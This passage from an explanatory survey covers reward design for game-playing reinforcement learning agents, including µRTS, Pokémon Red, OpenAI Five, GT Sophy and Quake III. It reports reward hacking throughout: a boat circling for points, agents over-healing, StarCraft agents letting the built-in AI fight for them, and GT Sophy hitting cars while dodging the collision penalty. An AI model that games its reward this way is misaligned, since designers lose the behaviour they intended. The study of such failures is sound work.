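| Sparse reward | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Sparse, with skipping | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
| Long guidance | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
| Long, with skipping | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| Short guidance | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 2.95 ± 4.48 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |
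| Short, with skipping | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Mixed guidance | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.67 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.37 |
| Mixed, with skipping | 10.67 ± 0.12 | 9.36 ± 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |

Against the random opponent, the best guided version scored 0.52, compared with 0.08 for the shaped reward and −0.07 for the sparse one. With ten seeds each, the gap between the guided and shaped scores is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But this version was the best of six guided versions, and its results varied considerably between runs. Short guidance did no better than the sparse reward. Even the best version failed to win at least about a quarter of its games against an opponent that acted mostly at random.

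In the combat-unit task, shaping distorted the agent's behavior in a way that the scores don't reflect. The shaped agent harvested every resource on the map before it started to build an army, probably because harvesting was the easiest reward to find. In the games that Huang and Ontañón show, it had three combat units by frame 1,410. An agent trained with short guidance and skipping, which harvested and built at the same time, had three by frame 890. Their average scores were nearly identical, at 9.57 and 9.48, because the task counted units regardless of when they appeared. In a real match, the shaped agent would have had no army to defend against an early attack.

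With long guidance, the main agent learned the same habit of harvesting first, although it never received a reward for harvesting. It had learned from the auxiliary agent's games for so long that it picked up that agent's way of playing. Shorter guidance left the main agent more room to find a better way to play, but gave it too little help in the hardest task. The designer therefore has one less set of weights to tune, but has to tune the guidance schedule.

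The shaped agents also played against the random opponent in many different ways. Some attacked early with workers, while others focused on harvesting and building units. Huang and Ontañón suspect that these styles earned similar shaped rewards. When trained with long guidance and skipping, the main agent almost always attacked early with workers, which is an efficient way to beat such a weak opponent.

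Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, use a related remedy with a single agent. They bias its choices towards the designer's advice at first, then gradually reduce the bias to zero. In their experiments, the agent still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading. They also found that Harutyunyan and colleagues' method for turning any reward into a potential contains an error, so it can change the best policy. When they corrected the error, good advice no longer made learning faster.

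### Telling a bad reward from bad learning

If an agent plays poorly but earns a high reward, the reward function is probably faulty. To judge what counts as high, the designer needs a standard, such as the return of the intended behaviour, calculated with the same rewards and discount factor as in training. A recorded human game or a simple hand-written program can stand in for the intended behaviour. If the agent earns less than this standard, training has either failed to find the intended behaviour or not yet run long enough to find it.

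CoastRunners had a clearly bad reward, because circling the lagoon scored more than finishing the race could. In the Bulbasaur case, agents without the healing reward completed about six more events per game and visited about 2,500 more places, which together were worth about 25 points. Agents with the reward healed about 390 more times. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting and the reward for levels, healing earned more if each heal restored just 3 per cent of one Pokémon's health. The reward was therefore probably to blame, and more training would not have stopped the habit.

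The µRTS agent that harvested first looks more like a failure of learning. It earned 7 points for each combat unit, as much as for harvesting seven resources. It built its third unit about 50 decisions (520 frames) later than the guided agent did, which reduced the discounted value of those 7 points by about 40 per cent. It would probably have earned more shaped reward by building units earlier. It seems to have learned the easy part of the task first and then never adapted its play to the rest.

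Even when a human game earns more reward than the agent's, the reward may have a loophole that neither has found. It is also hard to tell a failed run from an unfinished one. If the return is still rising, more training may help, but a plateau does not prove that the agent will not improve further. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents with a shaped reward led agents rewarded only for the game's result by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48, so the sparse reward's measured disadvantage depended partly on when the agents were compared.

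A flaw in the game software can also distort what agents learn, even when the reward is correct. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early StarCraft II experiments without shaped rewards. Returns rose because the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, at which point StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought competently. Comparing returns would not have revealed this, since the team really was doing better. The researchers discovered it by watching the games, then changed the software so that the built-in player could not take over.

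*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording real measures of success separately from the training reward. In a game, these might include the win rate, the time to win and how often each event occurs. A win rate alone would not have shown that some agents let StarCraft's computer player fight for them, and a count of units did not show that one agent built its army late.

### Do small errors ruin behaviour?

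Cases like these have led many researchers to regard reward functions as fragile. *Jsevillamol's Shortform* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the common view that goals are "very brittle" because optimisation amplifies small mistakes. The argument depends on several premises.

The claim that event rewards distort what is learned assumes that the reward function differs from the true objective somewhere. Event rewards almost certainly do, since designers largely guess the weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. The book considers most practical reward functions hackable to some degree by that definition.

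For an error in the rewards to distort what is learned, some behaviour must also earn more than the intended one, and the agent must be able to carry it out. The size of the error is a poor guide to whether both conditions hold. A tiny reward for movement can outweigh all other rewards if the agent can collect it thousands of times, while a large reward that it can collect only once may change nothing.

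Event rewards distort what is learned only if training finds the behaviour that exploits them. A weak agent may never find it, so a reward function can work well for years and then fail with a better training method. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw this within a single experiment, where a grid agent got worse as it learned. This condition is the most worrying for the future because better training is more likely to meet it.

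Finally, the behaviour must be much worse by the true objective, and the evidence for this is mixed. The boat in CoastRunners never finished the race, but some distortions do little harm. We can't tell from collections of failures how often the harm is serious, because people rarely report faulty rewards that cause no trouble.

A bug in OpenAI Five's reward function heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25. The system still won two of its first three games against an amateur team ranked in the 93rd percentile of players, and two of three against a semi-professional team in the 99th, as OpenAI reported in June 2018. Jsevillamol cites this as good performance from a seriously faulty reward function, but calls the evidence "hardly conclusive".

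The effect of the level-25 penalty bug in OpenAI Five depends partly on how often heroes reached that level, which OpenAI did not report. Heroes need a great deal of experience to reach level 25, so they get there late in a match, if at all. Since OpenAI Five tended to press for a fast win, many training games may have ended before any hero reached it, in which case the bug would have had little influence. Even in longer games, discounting would have weakened the penalty's effect. With a half-life of five minutes, a penalty 20 minutes away has a sixteenth of its full weight.

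The penalty's effect also depends on whether the agent could avoid it without losing much other reward. Heroes gain experience from much of what helps a team win, so a hero near level 25 could have stayed below it either by keeping away from fights and creeps, which would have meant losing other rewards, or by winning sooner, which the designers wanted anyway. If neither was possible, the penalty would have lowered the return without giving the agent much reason to play differently. Self-play could have hidden some of the damage, because both teams had the same faulty reward and any tendency to avoid gaining levels would have affected them equally.

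The improvement after the fix doesn't show how much the level-25 penalty mattered, because OpenAI compared the original training run with one in which it had fixed several bugs at once, including rare crashes during training. A reply to Jsevillamol's post points out that OpenAI Five had many other shaped rewards, which may have kept its play sensible. The episode is good evidence that one large error in a long list of rewards need not ruin an agent's play. It is much weaker evidence about errors in the rewards for gold or health, which affect play from the first minute.

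Jsevillamol suggests distorting a reward function to see how much distortion it takes before the agent's behaviour breaks down. Pleines and colleagues came close to this when they removed or rescaled individual rewards in Pokémon Red. The table shows the average number of milestones their agents reached, out of seven, and the spread across five runs.

| Starting Pokémon and change to the rewards | Milestones reached |
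|---|---|
| Squirtle, no change | 4.19 ± 0.2 |
| Squirtle, no reward for levels | 4.60 ± 0.7 |
| Squirtle, no reward for healing | 3.94 ± 0.2 |
| Squirtle, ten times the reward for new places | 1.04 ± 0.1 |
| Squirtle, no reward for new places | 0.00 ± 0.0 |
| Bulbasaur, no change | 2.89 ± 0.1 |

Removing the reward for levels did no measurable harm, but removing the reward for new places stopped all progress. The healing reward was mostly harmless for Squirtle but disastrous for Bulbasaur, whose health-draining move let it heal during battle. A designer who tested only with Squirtle would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

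## Using rewards to set a playing style

In the cases so far, designers added event rewards to help an agent win or progress. Some designers also want the agent to play in a particular style. A game studio may need a practice opponent that attacks recklessly, or a computer driver that wins without ramming other players off the road. These style rewards are part of the true objective, so the agent should still be following them when training ends.

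A style reward has to change which policy is best, so it shouldn't be judged by whether it preserves the policy that wins most often. Suppose a cautious fighter wins 70 per cent of its rounds and an aggressive one wins 60 per cent, but the studio would rather sell a game with the aggressive one. If a win earns 1 and a loss 0, the studio has to make aggression worth more than 0.1 per round, or the cautious fighter remains the better policy. The weight of the style reward therefore reflects how many wins the designer would give up for the style. Potential-based shaping can't make the aggressive fighter the better policy, because its extra rewards cancel out by the end of the game.

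The reward in *UBCL* (2025) resembles potential-based shaping but does set a playing style. The designer describes the style as a list of target numbers for the agent's behaviour. At each step, the agent gains reward if its own numbers move closer to the target and loses reward if they move away. The gains and losses from a detour cancel, as they do with a potential. But the final potential is not zero, so the agent keeps the total at the end, and that total is highest when its behaviour matches the target.

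A more suitable test measures winning and style separately. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) does this for an agent that fights machines. It reports the win rate and a style score, which is the fraction of the agent's damage that counts towards the requested style. The agent receives the style weights as an input, so a single network can play many styles. It favoured a powerful weapon called the Skykiller when the weights were zero, but mostly avoided it when that weapon's weight was negative. Agents trained on a single style did not always do better than this network.

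### Aggression in fighting games

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, built a research platform around five fighting games, including Street Fighter II. Their algorithms learned poorly from a reward of +1 for winning a round and −1 for losing it, so they also rewarded damage:

r = α [λ × (damage dealt) − (damage received) + bonus]

Here α only sets the scale. At the end of the round, the winner receives a bonus and the loser a penalty, and both grow with the winner's remaining health.

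The weight λ sets how aggressive the agent is. When λ is 1, the agent gains from an exchange of blows only if it deals more damage than it takes, but when λ is 3, it needs to deal only more than a third of the damage it takes. Li and colleagues set λ to 3 in three of the games and 1 in the other two, based on what worked in practice.

A λ of 3 also lets both fighters gain reward from the same exchange. If each loses 10 points of health, each receives a reward of 20 before scaling. In self-play, two copies of a fighter could therefore learn to trade blows. OpenAI prevented this kind of outcome in Dota 2 by subtracting the enemy team's rewards.

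Li and colleagues say they chose this reward to agree with the win rate, so that a policy that beats another also collects more reward on average. This is true of a single round between fighters with equal starting health, because the winner has lost less health, but it can fail over many rounds. Suppose both fighters start with 100 health. Fighter A wins 60 per cent of rounds with only 10 health left, and loses the rest after dealing 10 damage. With λ at 3 and no bonus, A earns 210 for a win and −70 for a loss, an average of 98. Fighter B earns 290 for a win and 170 for a loss, so it averages 218, more than twice as much as A, despite losing most of the rounds.

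A fixed bonus for winning, with an equal penalty for losing, would have to exceed 300 to put A ahead. A bonus proportional to the winner's remaining health would widen B's lead, because B wins by larger margins.

Training favors the policy that earns more reward against the same opponent. The next example compares a careful fighter with a brawler, again leaving out the bonus and discounting.

| | Careful fighter | Brawler |
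|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 70% | 50% |
| Damage dealt and received in a win | 100 and 60 | 100 and 80 |
| Damage dealt and received in a loss | 40 and 100 | 90 and 100 |
| Average reward with λ = 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Average reward with λ = 3 | 174 | 195 |

Raising λ from 1 to 3 makes the brawler the better policy, although it wins less often. Without discounting, a fixed bonus of 53 would reverse the ranking. But Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.94, and each step in Street Fighter II lasted eight frames. At 60 frames a second, a reward's weight halves with every 1.5 seconds of delay. Ten seconds before the end of a round, the bonus has about a hundredth of its value, so for most of the round the agent learns from the exchange of damage.

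The reward still produced capable fighters. One agent beat all the computer-controlled characters in Street Fighter II consecutively in more than 60 per cent of attempts. Li and colleagues also tried giving the agent special moves as single actions, which could make offensive play easier to learn. This did not significantly improve the win rate, and they note that constantly using special moves leaves a fighter vulnerable.

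*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho et al., 2019) trained aggressive, balanced and defensive fighters for the commercial game Blade & Soul by varying a time penalty, a penalty for distance from the opponent, and the weight of the agent's own health relative to the opponent's. The penalties push a fighter to close in and finish quickly, while a higher weight on its own health makes it more careful. The agents won 62 per cent of their matches against five professional players.

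A playing style can be set with only a few numbers. For example, *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) lists three versions of an air hockey agent's reward.

| Style | Scoring a goal | Conceding a goal | Causing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +2/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Aggressive | +1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Defensive | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |

The aggressive version rewards a goal scored as much as it penalises a goal conceded, which matches the goal difference. According to *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agents kept their mallets near the centre of the table and eagerly tried to intercept the puck. Their play was aggressive rather than balanced, perhaps because they misjudged the risk or because discounting reduced the weight of goals conceded later. The designers lowered the reward for scoring to 2/3, so that it takes three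 extra goals scored to offset two extra conceded.

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes a multiplier on the agents' penalties, which developers of the skating game could use to set the difficulty. Zero-sum rewards can prevent truces, but they can also change the style of play. When the rewards in Roller Champions were zero-sum, the agents became cautious and defensive and never attempted goals worth several points.

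An agent trained with a style reward may lose because of the training method rather than the style. *Diverse Behavior Is What Game AI Needs* (2019) used separate reward weights for winning, attacking and avoiding the opponent in a commercial online game. The aggressive agent failed to win when trained with A3C, a standard method, but an evolutionary method produced one that won efficiently.

### What GT Sophy earned on the track

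Racing drivers also have to win fairly, a requirement that damage and goals don't capture. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, Sony AI's agent for the realistic racing game Gran Turismo Sport. GT Sophy acted ten times a second. Its reward was a weighted sum of the terms below, and the designers tuned the weights by hand for each of three tracks.

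| Term | What the agent earned or lost at each step |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while off course |
| Off course | Minus the time spent off course, times speed squared |
| Wall | Minus the time spent touching a wall, times speed squared |
| Tyre slip | A penalty when tyres slid in a different direction from where they pointed |
| Passing | Metres gained or lost relative to each nearby opponent |
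| Any collision | −1 for contact with another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end collision | Minus the squared difference in velocity when hitting a car in front |
| Unsporting collision | −1 for contact that was probably the agent's fault |

For the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 kilometres an hour, the designers used speed instead of its square in the off-course penalty, dropped the tyre-slip term and added the unsporting-collision penalty, which they did not use on the other tracks.

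Some of these terms mainly helped the agent learn to drive fast. When Wurman and colleagues replaced the progress reward with a fixed penalty per step, the agent did not learn to complete the track. Without the off-course penalty, it left the track far more often and was slower.

Rewarding progress alone did not teach the agent to race, because it could follow a fast opponent and keep collecting reward without risking a crash. The designers therefore added a passing term. The agent also lost reward when an opponent gained ground on it, which encouraged it to defend its position and kept it from profiting by repeatedly falling back and passing the same car.

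But that protection is incomplete when rewards are discounted. GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896, so a reward 20 seconds away had about an eighth of its full weight. If the agent gained ground on a car and lost it 20 seconds later, it would still keep about 88 per cent of the passing reward in discounted terms. This may help explain why GT Sophy took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when this left the opponent enough room to pass it back, a weakness that Wurman and colleagues acknowledge.

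A referee made a related criticism in the *Peer Review File* published with the paper. In one race, three GT Sophy cars running close together fell behind the others until one broke away. The referee attributed this to the passing reward's short time horizon, and wrote that an experienced driver would often follow a rival for a while instead of fighting for seventh place.

### Writing sportsmanship as numbers

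Human judges called stewards decide whether a collision deserves a penalty. The rules they apply are ambiguous, and they consider the context, including how the contact affected both cars. GT Sophy received a signal when its car touched another, but the signal did not show who was to blame.

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team tried to turn these judgements into a reward. At first, they penalised every collision. The agent sometimes braked too much around other cars or gave way when they approached, because it lost reward even for accidents that others caused. When the team made the penalty very large as a demonstration, the agent pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

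The team then tried to penalise only collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit opponents without triggering the penalty. About a week before its first public race, in July 2021, it was pushing cars out of the way and blocking so aggressively that test drivers said the stewards would disqualify it.

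GT Sophy's reward combined a small penalty for any collision with larger penalties for the worst kinds. The agent couldn't avoid the small penalty by making a crash look like another driver's fault, and the larger ones could discourage clear misconduct without making it too cautious around other cars. In the July event, GT Sophy's team lost to four top human drivers by 86 points to 70. It received two collision infractions and a warning, while the humans received one infraction. After further changes to the training, the network and the rewards, GT Sophy's team won the October rematch by 104 to 52.

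The penalty for any collision no longer made the agent timid, partly because the agent had become a better driver. A collision penalty, like a penalty for failed attacks, can deter a beginner but not an expert, who crashes less often.

The choice of training opponents also affected how the agents drove. Agents that practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later faced GT Sophy, while those that practised against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. The final version trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents from earlier experiments.

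Another referee thought the discussion of etiquette meant only that certain collisions were forbidden. That describes the final penalties fairly well, but the failed rules show how hard it was to define those collisions. Aggressive blocking can also be unfair without any contact, and none of the eight terms penalised it directly.

Wurman and colleagues tested how much the collision penalties mattered by removing parts of them. This made the agent notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged all the resulting policies much too unsportsmanlike. Even the full reward captured only part of what the designers wanted, so people had to choose among the trained policies. A committee compared lap times, collisions and videos, and test drivers then raced against the finalists and gave their opinions.

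The team's goals for GT Sophy also changed. Peter Wurman told Digital Trends that the agent sometimes put two tyres on the grass, which was legal in the game. The game's maker, Polyphony Digital, wanted the agent to set an example of good racing style, so the team encouraged it to stay within the lines.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists a later reward, for Gran Turismo 7, that is consistent with this. Its off-course penalty applies when any tyre leaves the course, whereas the earlier game counted a car as off course only when at least three did. The later reward also penalises large changes in steering angle and frequent changes of direction. It keeps the terms for progress, walls and passing, and the fixed penalty for any collision. A more complex term is meant to penalise the agent only for collisions that are its fault, by the squared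 difference in velocity.

To compare GT Sophy with agents whose rewards a language model had written, Ma and colleagues measured sportsmanship by the time spent touching other cars and the time spent off course. An agent that exceeded the highest value among five GT Sophy agents on these measures counted as finishing last. These limits are easy to apply, but contact time includes collisions that others cause and does not capture unfair blocking without contact. Human judgement is also imprecise. People familiar with the game who compared pairs of agents on winning races, following the rules and good sportsmanship agreed with one another about 79 per cent of the time.

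### A defender that saves energy

A style reward can also serve an aim outside the game's rules. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, trained a defender for a simulated game of capture the flag between two marine robots. The defender tries to tag an attacker before it carries the flag home. The game doesn't penalize movement, but a real robot uses energy to move, so the researchers rewarded the defender for moving less.

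The defender earned 0.5 for each step it remained stopped and 0.4 for repeating any other action, and lost 0.5 for changing its speed or heading. Tagging the attacker before it took the flag earned 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever would return 0.5 / (1 − 0.99), or 50, half the reward for a tag. The energy term was therefore large enough to influence play. It also depended on the defender's actions, so it wasn't potential-based, although Kliem and Dasgupta present their shaping as potential-based.

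The energy term changed little against an easy attacker that followed a fixed path, because waiting on the path was already the best strategy. Against a harder attacker that dodged the defender, the defender learned with the energy term to sit almost still beside its flag. The attacker avoided the defender on the way in and took the flag, and the defender tagged the attacker on the way out.

This saved movement but reduced the defender's score by about 50 to 60 per cent compared with the other shaped rewards. The game's scoring helps explain the drop, because the defender earns 2 points for tagging the attacker before it takes the flag. If the tag comes later, the defender only regains the 1 point it lost when the flag was taken, for a total of 0.

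Kliem and Dasgupta conclude that the energy term did not significantly degrade performance, which is hard to reconcile with the score falling by half. They also found that adjusting the term's weights made the defender move more and score better. Whether the original weights were too high depends on how many points the saved energy was worth, which the game's rules don't specify.

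## How weights are tuned: by hand, by search and by language models

Kliem and Dasgupta got a better defender by changing the weights after they had seen it play, and most designers work the same way. They train an agent, watch it, change a weight or add an event, and train again. Researchers sometimes call this "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. All eight research teams that described their reward design for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had adjusted a weighted sum by hand until the agent drove well enough.

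*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated versions of this loop, writes the task as a search for the reward function R that maximises the average of

F(A(R)).

Here A(R) is the policy that training produces with the reward R, and F scores how well that policy does what the designer wants. In the manual loop, F may be a win rate, a lap time or just the designer's impression. Every tuning method needs some F to compare one set of weights with another. If F doesn't reflect a fault in the policy, tuning can make the fault worse.

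Tuning by hand is slow because testing each value of F takes a training run. GT Sophy's successor for Gran Turismo 7 takes about ten days to train on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, according to Ma and colleagues. Trying every combination of three values for each of four weights would take 81 such runs, or more than two years if they ran one after another. OpenAI Five trained for months, and its designers changed little in their reward list after first setting it. Designers can save time by judging agents before training has finished, but the weights that work best early in training may not be the best in the long run. OpenAI's test of reward sharing ended too early to show whether the best early setting would stay the best.

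### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts try to train the best agent they could for a task called Hungry Thirsty. Each expert chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it ate on the step before. On each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and a thirsty agent can't eat until it drinks. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

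Even with so few numbers to choose, 53 per cent of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the experts' tendency to rate how good each situation was in itself, whereas the agent maximises the sum of rewards over many steps.

A ranking that looks sensible can then go wrong. Suppose the designer gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, and 1 for not being hungry. Suppose also that the food is six steps from the water. After drinking, the agent has about ten steps before it becomes thirsty again. It walks for six, eats for four and walks back thirsty for six. Ignoring discounting, the round trip earns

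6 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 − 6 × 1 = 1

over 16 steps, or about 0.06 per step. If the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns 0.5 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the tenth, which averages 0.35. The best policy is never to eat, although the designer gave the highest reward for eating.

Sixty-eight per cent of the experts also made the mistake of fitting the reward function to one algorithm or one group of settings. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that does well on its training data but badly on new data. An overfitted reward does better than some alternative under the settings the designer tuned it on, but worse across a wider range of settings.

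To test how much the training settings matter, the researchers built 5,196 reward functions for the same task, excluding obviously wrong ones. They trained agents with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, with different learning rates, and with several algorithms. Some reward functions worked well in one setting and badly in another, and the rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated. Some of this variation is expected, because changing the discount factor can change the best policy as well as the speed of learning. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, a meal six steps away counts for only a sixty-fourth of its value. But the rankings also shifted with the learning rate, which doesn't affect what the best policy is.

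A designer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor may therefore have to tune the weights again. Overfitting also makes ablations harder to interpret. If researchers tuned the rewards with a component of the training method in place, the agent may do worse without that component simply because the rewards no longer suit the method.

### Checking a reward before training

It would save a lot of time to catch a bad reward function before training an agent on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did in one game or part of a game. A person ranks several trajectories from best to worst, and a program calculates the return of each under the proposed reward function. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree.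 If there are no ties, it equals

(P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1. The full formula also corrects for ties.

Their example is a self-driving car with four possible outcomes, one of which is a gamble.

| Behaviour | Return | Rank by return | Rank by a cautious person |
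|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives safely nine times in ten, otherwise crashes | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The gamble returns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while the person would rather stay parked. The four behaviours form six pairs, and the rankings agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The designer can fix the one disagreement by raising the crash penalty above 90, which puts the gamble below staying parked. With a penalty of 100, the gamble returns −1, the rankings agree on all six pairs, and the coefficient rises to 1.

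Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient doesn't change if the designer multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds a potential-based reward, as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same situations.

In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Many of the reward functions came from Booth and colleagues' experts. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficients. Adding a chart of the two rankings raised this to 95 per cent. They also seemed to decide faster with the extra information, but the difference was not statistically significant and did not account for the time needed to rank the trajectories.

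Success here means matching the person's ranking, which was perfect in this experiment because the researchers generated it from the task's own score. Real people are less consistent. A ranking also covers only behaviour that somebody thought to include. For Hungry Thirsty, the coefficients from 12 varied trajectories closely matched those from 1,200, but a commercial game has far more ways to go wrong. The CoastRunners reward, for example, could have scored a perfect 1 if the ranking had left out a boat circling in a lagoon.

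### Evolving the weights in Quake III

A program can also adjust the weights while agents are still learning, so training doesn't have to restart after each change. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), with agents that played capture the flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to carry each other's flag home, and the team with more captures after five minutes won. Players could tag opponents, who then dropped any flag they were carrying and restarted at base.

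The game reported 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or losing a flag to the other team. Each of the 30 agents had its own weight for each event. The weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10, positive for good events and negative for bad ones.

Training worked on two levels. On the lower level, each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its own event rewards. On the upper, a program compared agents by how often they won. It estimated their Elo ratings from training games and occasionally paired an agent with another from the population. It then estimated the chance that a team of one would beat a team of the other, and used a threshold of 70 per cent to decide whether the weaker agent should copy the stronger. The copying agent took the other's network, event weights and training settings. Each copied number then had a 5 per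 cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

These changes are small. With 13 weights and a 5 per cent chance of changing each one, about half of all copies have the same event weights as the original. Doubling a weight takes four increases in a row. Raising or lowering a weight by 20 per cent never changes its sign, so the designers still decided which events to count and whether each was good or bad.

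Winning was not one of the 13 events, and adding it would have made little difference. The agents acted 15 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward lost half its value with every 4.6 seconds of delay. For nearly the whole match, a reward for the final result would have had almost no effect. The upper level has no discount factor, so a set of weights that leads to more wins tends to spread, however late in the match its benefits appear.

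The weights changed as the agents improved. Early in training, the agents earned a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for losing a flag roughly doubled. The agents also defended their own base more often towards the end, which fits the larger penalty.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions. Agents trained in self-play and rewarded only for the game's result learned nothing. Those rewarded with the points Quake shows on its scoreboard learned to play, but stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players, which the full agents passed. To test how well teammates find their way and cooperate, the researchers also put pairs of agents on unfamiliar maps with no opponents and counted the flags they captured.

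| Training partners | Event weights | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | Quake's points | 9 |
| Population of 30 | Quake's points | 14 |
| Population of 30 | Evolved | 23 |
| Population of 30, with a network that works at two speeds | Evolved | 37 |

The rise from 14 to 23 is the best evidence for evolving the weights, since the agents were otherwise trained alike. But the fixed weights were a weak baseline, because they were Quake's own points, which include no penalties and which nobody had tuned for training. Quake gives 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who has the flag, and 1 for tagging anyone else, picking up a flag or returning one. It is still unknown whether evolved weights would do better than weights chosen by a careful designer.

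The method's measure of success, winning, is very close to the true objective, but the agents had to beat only one another. After six hours of practice on a single complex map, two professional game testers could win consistently by mapping the agents' favourite routes and coordinating their own captures to avoid them. When the maps changed every game, they won only a quarter of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that copying is greedy, because it favours agents that win now over those whose weights might have led to better play later. The method also needs enough computing power to train 30 agents for about 450,000 games each.

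### A language model in the designer's place

Language models can make the search for weights less demanding, because they can use general knowledge to suggest which weight to change. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) tried this at Electronic Arts with a car that had to complete laps as fast as possible without leaving the track. The designers had already written reward terms for speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following the track, so OpenAI's o3 model only had to choose the four weights.

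The language model received a description of the game and the reward terms, and the goal in plain words. After each round of training, it also received all the weights tried so far, along with figures such as the share of laps completed, the share that ended off the road and the average speed. It then proposed new weights. Five agents were trained with each set of weights, from different random starting points, and each agent drove 50 test laps. A human expert tuned the same four weights using the same figures. Neither the expert nor the model saw the car drive.

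The expert always gave the speed reward a weight of 1 and ignored position across the road. After the first attempt, the expert added a weight of 1 for following the track, and from then on changed only the penalty for leaving the road.

| Round | Laps completed with the model's weights | Laps completed with the expert's weights | Expert's off-road penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial attempt | 12.4% | 0.0% | 1 |
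| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% | 10 |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% | 20 |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% | 50 |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% | 100 |

The model improved greatly after seeing one set of results, and ended at 80 per cent. The expert reached 94 per cent before a last change made the result worse. Since a designer can go back to the best weights, it is fairer to compare the model's 80 per cent with the expert's 94. Completed laps took about the same time, 850 steps for the expert's best agents and 855 for the model's.

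The expert's last change shows how sharply behaviour can depend on one weight. Doubling the penalty from 50 to 100 cut the share of completed laps from 94 to 26 per cent, and more than half of the attempts ran out of time. The average and spread that Afonso and colleagues report for the five agents fit only one set of results, in which one agent completed all 50 laps, one completed 15 and three completed none. An agent could therefore still learn to drive well with the larger penalty, but most did not. A heavy penalty for failed attacks can similarly discourage an agent early in training.

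With so few agents per round, luck could also explain some of the difference between the model and the expert. The error margins were calculated as if the 250 test laps were independent, although the laps came from only five trained agents. The study followed only one expert on one track.

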